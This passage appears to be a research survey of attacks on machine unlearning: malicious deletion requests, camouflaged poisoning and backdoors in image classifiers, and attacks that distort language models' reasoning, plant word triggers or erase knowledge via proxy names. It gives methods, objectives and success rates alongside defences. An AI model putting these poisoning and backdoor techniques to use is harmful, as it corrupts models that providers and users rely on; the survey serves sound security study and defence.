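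Even with retrieval, the attacker can choose which genuine images to delete. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random forget sets of each size from CIFAR-10 and unlearned each one with gradient ascent. Unlearning the worst set of ten images gave an error rate of 30.9% on the retain set, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. A better search might find even worse sets. But the attacker in this test could choose from the whole training set, while a real requester can normally delete only their own data and would need a way to predict which images would do the most harm.

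Exact unlearning was also slightly sensitive to which images were chosen, in a smaller test with 500 random selections for each forget-set size. Here larger forget sets did more harm, as expected when the only damage comes from having less training data.

Retrieval also has a practical drawback, because the provider has to keep all its training data. This is a problem if the provider promised to delete the data after training, or if the company that serves the model never had the data.

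### Over-unlearning near the decision boundary

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) considers a developer who trains a model and hands it to a cloud company that has a test set but no training data. People who want their data removed therefore have to upload it. The paper calls it over-unlearning when unlearning altered data leaves the model less accurate than unlearning the original data would have. For example, if unlearning some original dog photographs reduces accuracy on dogs from 90% to 88%, and unlearning altered versions of them reduces it to 80%, the model has over-unlearned.

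The first method blends each image with one from another class, to try to make the model forget some of that class too. This was not very effective. Blending cats into 400 photographs of aeroplanes lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on cats by at most 1.4 points, and using 2,000 blended photographs lowered it by up to 8.1. On two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, blending had no measurable effect.

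The second method moves each image towards the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another. Images near the boundary do more to determine where it lies, so unlearning them should shift it further. To find an altered image x′, the attacker minimises

‖x − x′‖² + c f(x′)

The first term keeps the change small. The function f decreases as the score of a wrong class chosen by the attacker rises relative to the others, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and watching the model's confidence scores. A version called Pushing-I keeps the last image the model still classifies correctly, and Pushing-II keeps the first one it gets wrong.

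This attack needs much less access than the black-box attack in *Unlearn and Burn* because it works with ordinary queries to the existing model, without a trial deletion. However, it does less damage and requires many more images. With 400 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, Pushing-I reduced overall test accuracy to 73.5%, compared with 79.3% after honest deletion. With 2,000 images, the figures were 66.4% and 78.7%.

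Most of the damage fell on the class that the attacker's images came from. Accuracy on aeroplanes was 87.8% before any deletion and 81.7% after an honest request to delete 400 images, but about 29.5% after the attack. An attack with 2,000 images reduced it to about 2%. A provider that checks only overall accuracy could therefore mistake the near-total loss of one class for a moderate decline.

The results also depended heavily on the dataset and the model. On CIFAR-100, neither version reduced overall accuracy by more than 0.6 points compared with honest deletion. On STL-10, Pushing-II with half of a class reduced accuracy from 50.2% to 32.8%, while Pushing-I had little effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 2.5 points for a ResNet, but by nearly 6 points for a VGG network, an older design.

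Hu and colleagues also directed the errors towards a chosen class. They pushed 2,000 aeroplane images towards the "cat" side of the boundary, and the unlearned model then labelled 378 test images of aeroplanes as cats under Pushing-I, compared with 5 after honest deletion. *Unlearn and Burn* includes a similar experiment, in which the attacker destroys accuracy on one chosen class while keeping the drop in accuracy on the others below 10 points. An attacker who can cause general errors this way may need few changes to the attack to cause specific ones.

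### Deleting data that helped the model

*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a preconditioned attack, in which the attacker contributes data before training and later asks the provider to delete exactly the same files. A hash check does not stop this attack, and a retrieval system would find and unlearn the images the attacker wanted removed.

The attacker makes these images by dataset condensation, a technique for packing the information in a large dataset into a few synthetic examples. Let T be the data the attacker knows and S the small synthetic set. A neural network φ turns each image into a list of features, and the attacker adjusts the pixels in S to minimise

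E ‖mean of φ(T) − mean of φ(S)‖²

where E is an average over many versions of the network with different weights. The synthetic images end up close to the centre of the real data. They are correctly labelled and do no harm during training, so Ma and colleagues call them benign.

The next table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after deleting either ordinary images or 100 condensed ones (0.2% of the training data). Accuracy before deletion was 89.52%. The attacker in this test knew the whole training set.

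| Unlearning method | After deleting ordinary images | After deleting condensed images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 89.39 | 69.79 |
| First-order update, which overwrites the images | 89.30 | 67.36 |
| Second-order update, which also uses the inverse Hessian | 89.58 | 57.51 |
| Amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the weight changes recorded during training | 86.01 | 10.25 |

An attacker who knew only 2% of the data still caused a gap of 11 to 14 points with the first three methods and 77 points with amnesiac unlearning. The attack also worked when the attacker used a different type of network from the provider's to make the images. Because the attack needs no queries, anyone who can contribute data early enough can carry it out more easily than the other two.

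Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew none of the other training data and used a similar public dataset instead. Against a model trained on MNIST-M, condensed images from MNIST reduced accuracy after gradient ascent to 74.86%, compared with 98.54% for ordinary deletions. This test favours the attacker, because MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds. On Tiny-ImageNet, with images condensed from CIFAR-10, the gap was only 6 percentage points.

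The damage comes from approximate updates that also remove knowledge the retain set supports. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the model losing the large amount of information held in the condensed images, but their own results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. A model trained on CIFAR-10 without any condensed images reached 89.72% accuracy, about the same as the model trained with them, so a provider that retrained from scratch on the ordinary data would lose almost no accuracy.

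Ma and colleagues tried five tools for detecting poisoned data on CIFAR-10. None flagged any of the condensed images, although they caught between 57.5% and 100% of the examples from three well-known backdoor attacks. The tools look for examples that stand out from clean data, which the condensed images don't. Ma and colleagues suggest monitoring the unlearning process instead, since condensed images take unusually large changes to unlearn. They also suggest measuring accuracy on a validation set after each update.

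The second suggestion would catch most of the attacks described so far if the provider checked each class separately before releasing the new model. The provider could then go back to the old weights. This protects the service but leaves the deletion request unfulfilled, and if the request involves genuine personal data, the provider may have to retrain after all.

### Later attacks and defences

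Some attacks cause damage that an accuracy check would not detect. *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* describes malicious deletion requests that make a model easier to fool with slightly altered inputs, so the harm appears only when someone supplies such inputs. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack that leaves the predicted labels unchanged but corrupts the model's estimates of its certainty. This could matter a great deal in a hospital, for example, if doctors review only the cases that a model marks as uncertain. To detect such attacks, a provider would have to test robustness and calibration as well as accuracy after each deletion.

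Other researchers have tried to make the original type of attack more practical. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies three weaknesses in earlier attacks: the attacker has to fix the target in advance, handling many attack requests takes too much computation, and the optimisation is unstable because a neural network's loss is not convex.

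Graph neural networks are especially open to this attack because their prediction about one item, such as an account on a social media site, also depends on the items linked to it. In *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026), the attacker creates a few new accounts, connects them to others and deletes them after the model has trained on them. The site has no false file to detect, because the accounts really were in the training data, and it can hardly refuse to let people close their accounts.

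The attacker chooses the features, labels and connections of the new accounts, aiming to keep accuracy nearly normal until those accounts are deleted and then make it collapse. Accuracy should also stay normal when other people delete their accounts. This is a two-level optimisation problem because each choice of accounts changes both the trained model and the unlearned one. The attacker does not see the provider's model or its outputs, so they train a substitute, use its predictions in place of the missing labels and approximate the unlearning step with gradient updates. They do need the original graph, which Zhang and colleagues consider realistic because many networks expose large parts of their graphs through public interfaces. Small deletion requests significantly reduced accuracy across several datasets and unlearning algorithms.

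*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) proposes a defence called healing, which repairs the model after a deletion. The provider holds back some of its data as spares. When somebody deletes a record, the provider finds the most similar spare and, if it is close enough, trains the model on it. A stricter version, the twins strategy, finds a substitute for each important record in advance. Healing can replace useful information that a deletion removes, even if the request was honest, but its effectiveness varies with the model and the data. The provider could also have used the spares for training from the start, and a close enough substitute brings back some of what the model was supposed to forget.

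Jasiorski and colleagues also deleted up to 30% of the training data at random, without any attack. Fully retrained models lost hardly any accuracy, while SISA models with three shards got steadily worse. They point out that most experiments isolate the attacker from other users, whereas a large service would process malicious requests alongside many honest ones. The honest requests might weaken the model further, or they might disrupt an attack that depends on a precise update. In the second case, a provider could gain some protection by handling requests in large batches, but nobody has yet tested this properly.

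## Targeted attack: poison that takes effect when other data are deleted

Retraining from scratch protects a provider from altered images, but not from camouflaged poisoning, which Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Hidden Poison*. The attacker asks the provider to delete records that really were in the training data. The provider removes them perfectly, and the new model then makes a mistake the attacker chose in advance.

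Di and colleagues give the example of a social media platform whose classifier sorts images into safe and unsafe. An attacker wants it to label one sexual image of a politician as safe shortly before an election. Ordinary poison takes effect as soon as the platform deploys the model. With camouflage, the attacker can choose the date by timing the deletion request.

### Four steps from training to misclassification

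1. The attacker adds two small sets of images to the clean training data: the poison and the camouflage data.
2. The provider trains on all three sets. The camouflage cancels the effect of the poison, so the model classifies the target image correctly and passes the provider's tests.
3. The attacker asks the provider to delete the camouflage.
4. The provider retrains on what is left, which is the clean data plus the poison. The new model misclassifies the target.

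Exact unlearning does not prevent this attack, because the poison is in the retain set R. Once the camouflage data are deleted, the retrained model M(R) is poisoned. An exact method produces M(R) by definition, and the better an approximate method works, the closer its result is to M(R).

### How the attacker makes the poison and the camouflage

Both sets have to pass inspection by a person, so the attacker starts with ordinary images, changes each pixel by at most 8 or 16 of its 255 brightness levels, and keeps the correct labels. Security researchers call this a clean-label attack.

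Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of a deer as a bird. The poison starts from pictures of birds. The attacker looks for small pixel changes Δ that minimise

1 − cos( ∇L(deer photo, "bird"), Σ ∇L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, "bird") )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When they point the same way, every training step that helps the model recognise the altered birds also pushes it towards calling the deer a bird. Ideally this would hold for all the weights that the model passes through during training, but that is too hard to compute, so the attacker settles for the weights of one model trained on clean data. Geiping and colleagues had published this technique, gradient matching, in 2021.

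Di and colleagues tried two ways of making camouflage. The simpler one is label flipping, which works when there are only two classes, +1 and −1. For every poisoned image x with label y, the attacker adds a copy with label −y. If the loss is −y f(x), where f(x) is the model's score, each pair contributes

−y f(x) + y f(x) = 0

and training proceeds as if neither image were there. The weakness is that every copy has the wrong label. A provider can remove them by looking for images that appear under both labels.

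The other way is to use gradient matching again, with the correct answer as the goal. The attacker takes ordinary pictures of deer and alters them until their gradients align with the gradient for calling the target a deer. This time the attacker uses a model trained on the clean data and the poison, because the camouflage has to correct that model. The method works with any number of classes, and all the labels are correct.

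The attacker needs to know the provider's type of network and be able to compute gradients on a trained model, for example by having the training data. Di and colleagues report some success when the provider used a different network from the attacker's, but they did only three runs for each pair of networks.

### How often the attack worked

In a test with a simple linear classifier that separates animals from machines, gradient matching succeeded in 7 of 10 runs and label flipping in 4 or 5, depending on how much the pixels could change. But gradient matching used twice as many camouflage images.

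The next table covers neural networks trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The poison and the camouflage each made up 0.6% of the training data, or about 300 images. Di and colleagues report the camouflage's success rate only for runs in which the poison worked, so the last column combines their two rates.

| Network | Target misclassified after the deletion | Target misclassified after the deletion and correct before it |
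|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In most failed attacks, the camouflage did not conceal the poison, which took effect from the start. Overall accuracy did not reveal the attack. For ResNet-18, it was 82.1% with clean data, 81.8% with poison and camouflage, and 81.9% after the deletion.

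Larger photographs required far more poison. On two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, the attacker altered about 13% of the training data, and the whole attack succeeded in 20% to 38% of runs. The attack also worked in two of five runs against amnesiac unlearning, an approximate method.

These rates are rough. Two tests on ResNet-18 used the same budget (1% poison and 1% camouflage), but the camouflage hid the poison in 80% of runs in one test and 20% in the other. The ratio of poison to camouflage also matters. With 2% poison and 1% camouflage, the poison always worked, but the camouflage hid it in only 20% of runs.

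Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a threat, because an attacker can rehearse the attack privately and use a version that works. If ten attempts each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 90% of the time. But each run in the experiments also used a different target image, and some images may be harder to attack than others. An attacker who needs to target a particular photograph cannot switch to an easier one.

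The attack weakens quickly as targets are added. With 1% poison spread over ten targets, the poison worked for 21% of them, and the camouflage hid it for only 15% of those. An attacker who wants to control many inputs is better off with a backdoor.

### From one image to any image with a trigger

In a camouflaged backdoor, the poison images carry a trigger and teach the model to associate it with the attacker's chosen class. The camouflage images carry the same trigger but have their correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore it. Deleting the camouflage images leaves only the association between the trigger and the attacker's class. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) describes an early version that works against both full retraining and SISA. Later attacks differ mainly in what they require of the attacker.

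*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) reduces the number of images the attacker needs. The attacker cannot see the provider's model, but has data similar to the provider's (in the experiments, a tenth of the training set) and trains a shadow model on them. The attacker then uses influence functions to work out how changing a camouflage image would affect the shadow model's loss on the poisoned images, and adjusts the pixels to make the backdoor as weak as possible. On CIFAR-10, 200 camouflage images and a few hundred poisoned ones were enough. The trigger worked on 21.9% of images before the camouflage images were deleted. Afterwards it worked on 100% if the provider retrained from scratch, which is the more faithful form of deletion, and on 80% to 84% with two approximate methods.

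The attack can also make a backdoor last longer than an ordinary one, which fades when a provider keeps training its model on new data. In one test, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% about 20 epochs (passes through the training data) after the last poisoned images arrived. When the attacker had the camouflage deleted at that point, the backdoor recovered and stayed above 50% for about 80 more epochs.

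*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) needs neither the shadow model nor the extra data. For camouflage, the attacker puts the trigger on some images, adds a little random noise and submits them with correct labels. The noise seems to matter less than the labels. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 17.7% of images at the best noise level and 20.6% when the noise was a hundred times weaker. Averaged over four kinds of trigger, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.1% without camouflage, 17.9% with it and 99.3% after SISA removed it. Three other datasets gave similar results.

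Alam and colleagues present the attack as more practical than earlier ones, for instance against a facial recognition company that collects photographs from the web but gives the public no access to its model. However, it uses five camouflage images for every poisoned one. If the trigger is a small checkerboard in the corner of the image, the attacker adds poison equal to 1% of the clean data and camouflage equal to 5%. If the trigger slightly warps the whole image, these amounts rise to 10% and 50%, more than most contributors could supply.

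*BadFU* (2025) applies the idea to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It suggests that so much camouflage may be necessary because the poisoned images all share one label while the camouflage images' labels are spread over many classes, so the model tends to overfit to the attacker's class.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, show that a deletion can create a backdoor even without poison. Their attacker has contributed only genuine images. They search for a subset of these images and a faint trigger such that, once the provider unlearns the subset, the model obeys the trigger. The search minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

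- the updated model's loss on normal images
- its loss on images with the trigger, when the attacker's class counts as the right answer
- the number of images to delete

An attacker who had contributed 10% of CIFAR-10 reached a success rate of 72.3% by having about 2% of the training data deleted with gradient ascent. An attacker who had contributed half of the dataset reached 92.3%, but accuracy on normal images fell from 91.0% to 78.9%, which a provider would notice.

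It is unclear how much of this success comes from the deletion. Carefully chosen pixel changes can often fool even an unmodified model, and the comparison attack used both a random subset and a random trigger. The results for this version come only from approximate unlearning, so they do not show that the attack works when the provider retrains.

In a second version, the attacker also poisons 1% of the training data, keeping the labels correct, and uses the deletion to strengthen a weak backdoor. The success rate rose from 37.4% to between 58.4% and 86.3%, depending on how much data the attacker contributed. When the attacker could only query the model and relied on a shadow model, success rates for both versions ranged from 22.3% to 77.3%.

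This paper also runs a small test of whether honest requests disrupt an attack. The version without poison still succeeded about 75% of the time when 60% of the images in the deletion batch came from other users. Large batches may therefore protect less than a provider would hope.

In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) impose two conditions that several earlier attacks did not meet. Every image must have its correct label, and the attacker may delete only records they submitted themselves. The second condition rules out the original form of the attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), in which the attacker poisons some images and later asks the provider to forget their clean counterparts.

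In this version, the attacker trains two neural networks. One adds a slightly different trigger to each poisoned image, and the other produces the camouflage. In each round, the attacker trains a shadow model on their output, simulates the deletion and adjusts both networks so that the trigger fails before the deletion and works after it. The trigger must also fail on a clean model, which rules out pixel changes that would fool any classifier.

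On CIFAR-10, with 1% poison and 3% camouflage, deleting 250 camouflage images raised the new attack's success rate from 8.9% to 89.0% under SISA and from 12.7% to 87.9% under gradient ascent. UBA-Inf, restricted to correct labels, reached 89.3% after deletion with SISA but only 54.1% with gradient ascent. In the new attack, gradient ascent also lowered the model's accuracy on normal images from 93.4% to 83.2%. Zhao and colleagues say that deleting the same number of clean images lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

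The SISA result is surprising because the deletion leaves five sixths of the camouflage in place. In a separate test with 2% camouflage instead of 3%, the success rate before any deletion was only 21.8%. Perhaps the attacker's networks concentrate most of the suppression in the images the attacker plans to delete.

The next table shows, for each backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the percentage of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. The figures come from different set-ups, so small differences mean little.

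| Attack | What the attacker needs | Attacker's images, relative to the training data | Labels | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, no poison | The model's weights | 10% to 50% | Correct | Not given | 72.3 to 92.3 (gradient ascent) |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, with poison | The model's weights | 10% to 50% | Correct | 37.4 | 58.4 to 86.3 (gradient ascent) |
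| UBA-Inf | Similar data and a shadow model | Under 2% | Wrong on the poison | 21.9 | 100 (full retraining) |
| ReVeil | Only their own images | 6% to 60% | Wrong on the poison | 17.9 | 99.3 (SISA) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Similar data and a shadow model | 4% | Correct | 8.9 | 89.0 (SISA) |

All of these backdoors work to some extent before the deletion. With random triggers and random deletions, Liu, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of only about 2%, so a rate of 18% or 22% means the trigger already works fairly often. The provider does not see this in ordinary tests because its test images do not contain the trigger.

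### Checking the data, the requests and the model

Checking that the records in a deletion request were in the training data does not stop this attack, because they were. A stricter rule would delete everything a contributor had submitted whenever they asked to delete any of it, which would remove the poison along with the camouflage. But an attacker could submit the poison and the camouflage from different accounts, and many honest contributors want to delete one photograph and keep the rest.

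Scanning for poison before training looks more promising, but camouflage makes it less reliable. Huang, Mao and Zhong tested three filters for suspicious training images. With camouflage present, two caught only about 10% of the poisoned images, and the third caught about 30% at best. After filtering, the attack still succeeded more than 85% of the time once the provider deleted the camouflage. Wrong labels are easier to spot, but clean-label attacks don't use them. Di and colleagues acknowledge that a defence against Geiping's form of poison might also stop theirs, although an attacker could then switch to another form.

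Alam and colleagues tested three tools that examine the trained model. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign images to each class, and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. On CIFAR-10, all three tools detected the checkerboard backdoor when there was one camouflage image for each poisoned one, but none did when there were five. Such tools are also unlikely to find the original attack in *Hidden Poison*, which affects a single photograph and has no trigger.

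A provider could scan again after the deletion, when the backdoor is active. This worked against UBA-Inf with a simple trigger, but not with the more sophisticated Narcissus trigger. Huang, Mao and Zhong consider scanning after every request too slow. A provider that retrains periodically, as CNIL allows, would spend less time scanning because it could scan once for each new model.

Repairing the model also has to wait until after the deletion, at least with exact unlearning, because retraining discards any earlier repair along with the old weights, and the poison is still in the data. Repairing the retrained model reduced the success rate of the simple trigger from 100% to about 10%, but Narcissus still worked on 83.5% to 90.5% of images.

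Another option is to examine the requests. The 2023 paper on backdoors reported that its two checks could identify camouflage images effectively. Huang, Mao and Zhong tested two such checks against UBA-Inf, with mixed results:

- One check measures how uncertain the model is about each image in a request. With a threshold that rejected 10% of honest images, the backdoor on CIFAR-10 still reached a success rate of 73.2% after full retraining.
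- The other measures how much SISA's constituent models disagree about an image. With three shards, it reduced the success rate on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, from 100% to 1.7%, but on CIFAR-10 the rate was still 92.1%. With five shards, the rate on GTSRB rose to 55.4%.

Refusing to delete a tenth of honest images is also hard to reconcile with a legal right to erasure. A provider could investigate flagged requests instead of refusing them, but someone would then have to decide what counts as a malicious request to delete genuine data.

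To filter by gradients, a provider would compute each training example's gradient and look for groups that pull the weights in opposite directions. This should expose label flipping, where the gradients cancel exactly. Gradient-matched camouflage is harder to find because it aligns with the gradient of a target image that the provider has never seen. The filter would also need at least one extra pass through the data, and it might flag rare but clean examples, whose gradients can be unusual too.

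Monitoring how the model's behaviour changes takes fewer resources, but the ResNet-18 figures show that average accuracy is the wrong thing to monitor. Alam and colleagues suggest, but do not test, examining the images in a deletion request together with the model's outputs. This could work well for backdoors, since the camouflage images contain the trigger. If the updated model starts assigning many of the deleted images to the same wrong class, the provider has good reason to suspect an attack. The provider would have to keep the images until after the test, which would probably miss an attack on a single photograph.

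### Using unlearning to remove poison

A provider that discovers poison in its training data can try to unlearn it. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) does this without identifying the poisoned records. It recovers the trigger from the model itself and then makes the model unlearn that trigger. Most other methods start from a list of poisoned records, which is likely to be incomplete in practice.

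An incomplete list of the poisoned data changes which method is best. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) point out in *Potion* that even retraining then fails, because the undiscovered poison teaches the new model the same backdoor. They cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which two leading approximate methods, SCRUB and Bad Teacher, had limited success, and only once the provider had found at least 80% of the poison. These methods try to preserve what the model learned from the rest of the data, which still includes the undiscovered poison.

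A method called selective synaptic dampening avoids further training. It estimates how important each weight is for the discovered poison, I(F), and for the training data as a whole, I(D). If I(F) is more than α times I(D), the method multiplies the weight by

β = min( λ I(D) / I(F), 1 )

where α sets how many weights change and λ sets how much they shrink. Undiscovered poison hardly affects I(D), because it is a small part of the data. And since all the poisoned images share a trigger, weakening the weights that recognise it in some of them should weaken it for the others.

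A poor estimate can make the method shrink a weight that the model needs. Schoepf and colleagues use a measure of importance that produces fewer extreme values and choose α by checking how far accuracy falls on the known poison. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2% to 2% of the data poisoned, and varied the number of poisoned images discovered from one to all of them.

| Method | Poison removed | Average loss of accuracy |
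|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the discovered poison | 40.68% | Not given |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 83.41% | 5.68 points |
| Schoepf and colleagues' version | 93.72% | 1.41 points |

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reports much less encouraging results. Several practical methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poison from image classifiers and language models. These methods included SCRUB and NegGrad+, the latter a form of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set. The type of poison may explain part of the difference. The main experiments in *Potion* used a visible trigger common to all the poisoned images, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues included targeted poison, which need not share a pattern.

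Camouflage makes it harder to counter the poison in time. Before the deletion, the provider has little reason to look for poison, and afterwards it has just erased the best clue, the camouflage. Attackers may also be able to remove evidence from the model itself. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes a backdoor that the attacker removes by unlearning after using it, so a provider that investigates later may find nothing wrong with the model.

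## Deletion requests that damage or steer language models

The attacks on image classifiers adjusted pixels a little at a time, and they succeeded when the classifier gave a wrong label. Text does not allow such small adjustments, because a language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A reasoning model also writes out its working before it answers. If an attacker changes only the answer, the working contradicts it and a reader may notice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, try to change both the working and the answer.

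### Choosing records that change a model's reasoning

In one targeted attack, the attacker poses as an ordinary user and asks the provider to delete certain training records. The attacker wants the updated model to answer a few chosen questions wrongly and give reasoning that seems to support the wrong answers.

Choosing a forget set is a two-level optimisation problem, because the set's value to the attacker depends on the model that results from unlearning it. This problem is harder for language models than for image models.

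First, the goal has no gradient because it combines two yes-or-no tests for each question. The answer must be wrong, and the working must be coherent enough. Chen and colleagues therefore write a false script for each question, with a wrong answer and working that leads to it, and maximise the probability that the unlearned model produces it.

Second, the model's reasoning can be long, which leaves little training signal for each token. An extra term therefore rewards words that steer the reasoning towards the false conclusion and penalises words that steer it away. For example, to make a model call a negative film review positive, the attacker promotes words such as "exciting" and "excellent".

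Third, each record is either in the request or not, so the attacker cannot improve the choice gradually. Chen and colleagues replace this yes-or-no choice with a weight ωᵢ between 0 and 1 for each record sᵢ. They also avoid simulating the deletion for every candidate set by comparing gradients at the original weights θ:

maximise ⟨ ∇A(θ), Σ ωᵢ ∇L(sᵢ; θ) ⟩

Here A combines the script and the steering words. The same kind of inner product predicts how a gradient ascent step on one dataset changes the loss on another. Because the sum is linear in the weights, each record gets its own score, and the attacker can simply request deletion of the highest-scoring records.

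In a second version, the attacker adds the same 20 tokens to every record in the request. This gives the attacker more control, but it works only if the provider accepts altered data.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two reasoning models, Skywork-OR1-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They targeted 20 reviews that the models classified correctly. The provider unlearned 1% to 5% of the training data by gradient ascent, and another language model checked whether the reasoning matched the answer. The attack outperformed random choices in every trial. At 5%, requests with optimised tokens succeeded three times as often as the same records with random tokens. In one successful attack, the model cited the word "superior" in a negative review to justify a positive verdict. In one failed attack, the answer changed but the reasoning still supported the correct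 one.

The method can also damage a model's written reasoning without making its answers worse. On a smaller model trained on safety questions, deleting 2% of the data reduced the reasoning's overlap with the reference text by about 40%, and deleting 10% reduced it by about 70%. The answers matched the reference at least as well as before.

Chen and colleagues call the version with unaltered records an "exact unlearning attack", but the provider in these experiments uses approximate unlearning methods, so the results do not show that retraining from scratch would distort a model's reasoning.

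The black-box test is also weaker than it looks. The attacker used their own model to choose records from a Twitter dataset, and the provider unlearned them from a model fine-tuned on film reviews. A provider that checked whether the tweets were in its fine-tuning data would have rejected the request. Chen and colleagues report transfer scores such as 0.85 and 0.94, but these are fractions of the best result in the test, so they don't give the success rate.

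### Making ordinary words trigger failure

*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler attack that needs no optimisation. It applies when a provider lets users upload the text they want the model to forget. The attacker rewrites about a third of the questions in that text to include "please", as in "Please tell me...", and the inserted words make up only about 2% of the text. After unlearning this text, the model often fails to answer unrelated questions that contain "please".

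This works because unlearning often trains a language model to respond as if it lacked the knowledge when certain cues appear, without removing that knowledge. A model that has unlearned a book may fail to say where the Eiffel Tower is if the prompt also mentions the book. Gradient ascent does not distinguish the book's title from the ordinary words around it, so those words can become cues too. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares the forget set to poisoned data whose words accidentally become backdoor triggers, whereas Ren and colleagues' attacker creates such a trigger on purpose.

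They tested the attack on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, with 10% of the data in the forget set. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how much of the correct answer the model reproduces for questions it should still be able to answer. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent. The third method trains the model to say it doesn't know.

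| Model and unlearning method | "Please" in question, honest request | No "please", after attack | "Please" in question, after attack | "Please" in question, after attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, gradient difference | 0.683 | 0.752 | 0.160 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, NPO | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.217 | 0.734 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, "I don't know" | 0.496 | 0.574 | 0.164 | 0.596 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient difference | 0.405 | 0.378 | 0.056 | 0.216 |
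| Mistral 7B, NPO | 0.556 | 0.584 | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Mistral 7B, "I don't know" | 0.437 | 0.515 | 0.192 | 0.373 |

The goal is untargeted because the attacker does not care which answers fail, but the mechanism resembles a backdoor. A provider that tests the model only on questions without the trigger would notice few problems.

The defence in the last column, scope-aware unlearning, joins a question from the forget set to one from the retain set and trains the model to answer the retain-set question normally. It protected LLaMA almost completely but Mistral only partly. Filtering out the examples with the highest loss worked poorly on both models, because the altered questions look natural. Further training on clean data repaired some of the damage but also brought back some of the knowledge the model was supposed to forget.

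### Deleting some names to damage another

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* describes another targeted attack, in which the attacker submits only names. The attacker asks the provider to remove things that are eligible for removal, called proxies, to damage the model's knowledge of a target that no request mentions. The target might be a company, a medical term or a demographic group.

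The attack exploits superposition, in which a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions in its internal activity. If two names share a direction, an update that disrupts one can also disrupt the other.

To find proxies, the attacker does the following:

1. They put each name into several standard questions and average the model's internal activity at that name, separately for each layer.
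2. They rescale the resulting vectors h to h̃ = C^(−1/2) h, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors in that layer. Otherwise, features common to all names would make every pair look similar.
3. They count two names as overlapping if the cosine between their rescaled vectors is at least 0.9 in some layer.
4. They discard names that overlap with the target in very few layers, which may be a coincidence, and names that overlap with almost everything, which would damage the whole model. They then choose the names with the highest cosines.

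The researchers drew proxies from 100,000 entities in Wikidata, a public database. A separate language model scored answers from 0 to 1 on three questions about each entity, such as "What is X?" Before any deletion, the average score for the targets was between 0.83 and 0.93. The table shows how far scores fell after gradient ascent.

| Model and type of target | Targets, chosen proxies deleted | Unrelated entities, chosen proxies deleted | Targets, random names deleted |
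|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, general facts | 0.344 | 0.172 | 0.023 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, medical terms | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, demographic groups | 0.569 | 0.093 | 0.060 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general facts | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.043 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical terms | 0.242 | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, demographic groups | 0.276 | 0.054 | 0.063 |

The drop averaged 0.331 with chosen proxies and 0.052 with random names across both models, all three target types and two unlearning methods. After the attack, one model described Australia as a science fiction film and death as a video game. It also agreed to help a spammer describe Nintendo as a medical technology provider, which it had refused to do before the attack, and cited the Wii Balance Board.

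An attacker without access to the provider's model can choose proxies using another model from the same family. Attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caused drops of 0.09 to 0.17 when the proxies were chosen with a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.15 to 0.29 with a 14-billion-parameter model, and 0.15 to 0.36 with direct access to the target model.

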